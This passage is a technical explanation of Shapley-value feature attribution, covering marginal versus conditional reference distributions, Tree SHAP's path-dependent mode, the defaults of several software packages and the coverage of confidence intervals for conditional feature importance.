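Sampling from an estimated conditional distribution need not take much longer than sampling from the marginal one. In one of Olsen and colleagues' simulations, explaining 250 predictions took 36 minutes of processor time with marginal draws and 37 with conditional Gaussian draws. Nearly all of that time was spent running the model about 16 million times. Separate projection pursuit regressions took less than two minutes in total, almost all of it for training, and explaining all 250 predictions took only half a second of that.

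The computation needed rises steeply with the number of features. On the census data, which have 14 features, the marginal method took 70 minutes of processor time, the autoencoder five and a half days, the separate boosted trees 35 days, and the separate random forests 98 days. The version of the surrogate method that lists every set ran out of memory because it needed 491 million rows.

#### Why trees favour the marginal version

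The structure of some models makes the marginal calculation very fast. For a linear model it needs only the coefficients and the averages. For a decision tree, one can start from a formula in Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*:

$$v(S)=\sum_{\ell}q_\ell(S)\,w_\ell$$

where $w_\ell$ is the output at leaf $\ell$ and $q_\ell(S)$ is the probability that a completed input reaches that leaf.

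Suppose the dropped features all come from one background person. Look at the tests on the way to a leaf. Some features pass their tests only with the applicant's value; call their number $a$. Others pass only with the background person's value; call their number $b$. (If a feature fails with both values, the leaf is out of reach.) The completed input reaches the leaf only if all of the first group are known and all of the second are dropped. Counting the orders in which a feature's arrival changes this gives each feature in the first group

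$$w_\ell\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

and each feature in the second group

$$-\,w_\ell\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

Summing these over the leaves and averaging over background people gives the marginal Shapley values without listing the $2^M$ sets. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves and background people.

Zhu and colleagues' formula also holds for the conditional version. The shortcut doesn't, because the background people who count as comparable change with $S$.

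### Tree SHAP's path-dependent version

Tree SHAP, the fast method for trees in the `shap` package, can also run without background data. In that case, it follows the input's branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on a dropped feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way.

Those shares carry some information about how the features depend on one another, but only in the order in which the tree happens to test them. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree in 90% of cases, which is a correlation of 0.8. The model is $5x_1+5x_2$, and its tree tests $x_1$ first. At the input $(1,1)$:

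| Known features | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $x_1$ | 7.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| $x_2$ | 7.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If only $x_1$ is known, the path-dependent method follows the branch for $x_1=1$, where 90% of the training rows have $x_2=1$, and gives the conditional value. If only $x_2$ is known, the method reaches the test on $x_1$ first and weights its two branches equally, which gives the marginal value. The marginal and conditional attributions are both $(2.5,\,2.5)$. The path-dependent attributions are $(3.5,\,1.5)$, but they would be $(1.5,\,3.5)$ for a tree that computes the same function and tests $x_2$ first.

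The attributions $(3.5,\,1.5)$ are also the causal ones if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, but only by coincidence. Training algorithms choose the order of the tests to improve predictions, not to match the causal order.

When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg which distribution the method assumes, he answered "the distribution generated by the tree". Aas and colleagues found that the method estimated the conditional values almost no better than Kernel SHAP. Its error was 1.181, against 1.182 for Kernel SHAP, in the test with ten skewed features, and it was worse than Kernel SHAP with ten Gaussian features at high correlations.

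### What the packages return

According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of Tree SHAP default to the marginal version and keep the path-dependent one as an option. A chart labelled "Tree SHAP" could therefore show either, so readers need to know the setting to identify the reference distribution.

| Package | What it explains | Reference distribution |
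|---|---|---|
| `shap`, tree models | single predictions | marginal by default, or path-dependent |
| `shap`, Kernel SHAP | single predictions | marginal |
| `shapiq` | single predictions | marginal, or conditional through a simple tree-based regression |
| `shapr` | single predictions | conditional; also marginal, causal and asymmetric |
| `sage` | a model's overall accuracy | marginal |
| `xplainfi` | a model's overall accuracy | marginal or conditional |

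The `shapr` package of Jullum and colleagues has no default estimator, so the user must choose one from a list that includes all the main types described above. Choosing "independence" gives marginal values, which Jullum and colleagues include for reference but don't recommend. The causal and asymmetric options are off by default, and the package draws 1,000 samples per set unless the user changes that number.

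The package also returns the $\mathrm{MSE}_v$ score, so a user can try several estimators and keep the one with the lowest score. The standard deviations it reports are easier to misread because they cover only the error from sampling the feature sets. That error is zero when the package evaluates every set, but the attributions are still wrong if the estimated distribution is badly wrong.

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes an R package that measures how important features are to a model as a whole. It includes marginal and conditional versions of SAGE. For the conditional version, the user can choose Gaussian draws, conditional inference trees or adversarial random forests, which handle mixed data but need more computation. The original SAGE method gives intervals around its estimates, but Burk and colleagues left them out of the package's statistical tests because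 nobody has established how often they contain the true value.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* tries to supply intervals with known coverage for the conditional version. The calculation has three steps:

1. Split the data into three parts. For each part, estimate the features' joint distribution from the other two, normally with a Gaussian copula.
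2. For each person in the held-out part, draw random orders of the features and estimate how much learning feature $j$ reduces the squared error of the best guess.
3. Average these reductions over all $n$ people, and add and subtract 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$.

The second step needs a correction because the average of a few random draws is a noisy guess. In the $10x_2$ example with only $x_1$ known, the true squared error is 36. A guess based on 20 draws would have a squared error of 37.8 on average, because its noise adds 36/20. The paper removes this bias by splitting the draws into two halves, making a guess from each, and multiplying the two errors instead of squaring one.

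With 500 rows and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance in 91% to 96% of simulated datasets. The results were worse when $x_1$ and $x_2$ were correlated:

| Correlation | Coverage for $x_1$ | Coverage for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

The paper attributes the failure to near-collinearity, where one feature almost determines the other, and reports that more data doesn't fix it. For correlations of about 0.9 or higher, it recommends treating the features as a group or using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. That threshold looks too high, because at a correlation of 0.6 the intervals for $x_2$ missed the true value in about 13 of 60 datasets instead of the expected three. In another of its simulations, with a correlation of 0.8, coverage was 77% and 70%.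 The intervals are therefore least reliable for correlated features, where the choice between marginal and conditional values matters most.

Assuming the wrong distribution can also reduce coverage. Coverage fell to 80% and 88% when the dependence between $x_1$ and $x_2$ was strongest among low values, which a Gaussian copula cannot represent. The paper proves that the resulting bias is small if the assumed distribution is close to the true one, but this closeness is hard to check with real data.

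These intervals describe a feature's importance across the whole dataset, so they don't show how uncertain a rejected applicant's own attributions are. Zhu and colleagues give a range for a single prediction's marginal values, but it measures how far an attribution could move if a few more people of unknown outcome were added to the tree's leaves. For example, if 20 of the 60 people in a leaf defaulted, one more person would put the default rate somewhere between 20/61 and 21/61. The user chooses how many people to add in total, and the method finds the widest range over all the ways to distribute them among the leaves. It assumes that the tree's splits and the reference distribution stay the same.
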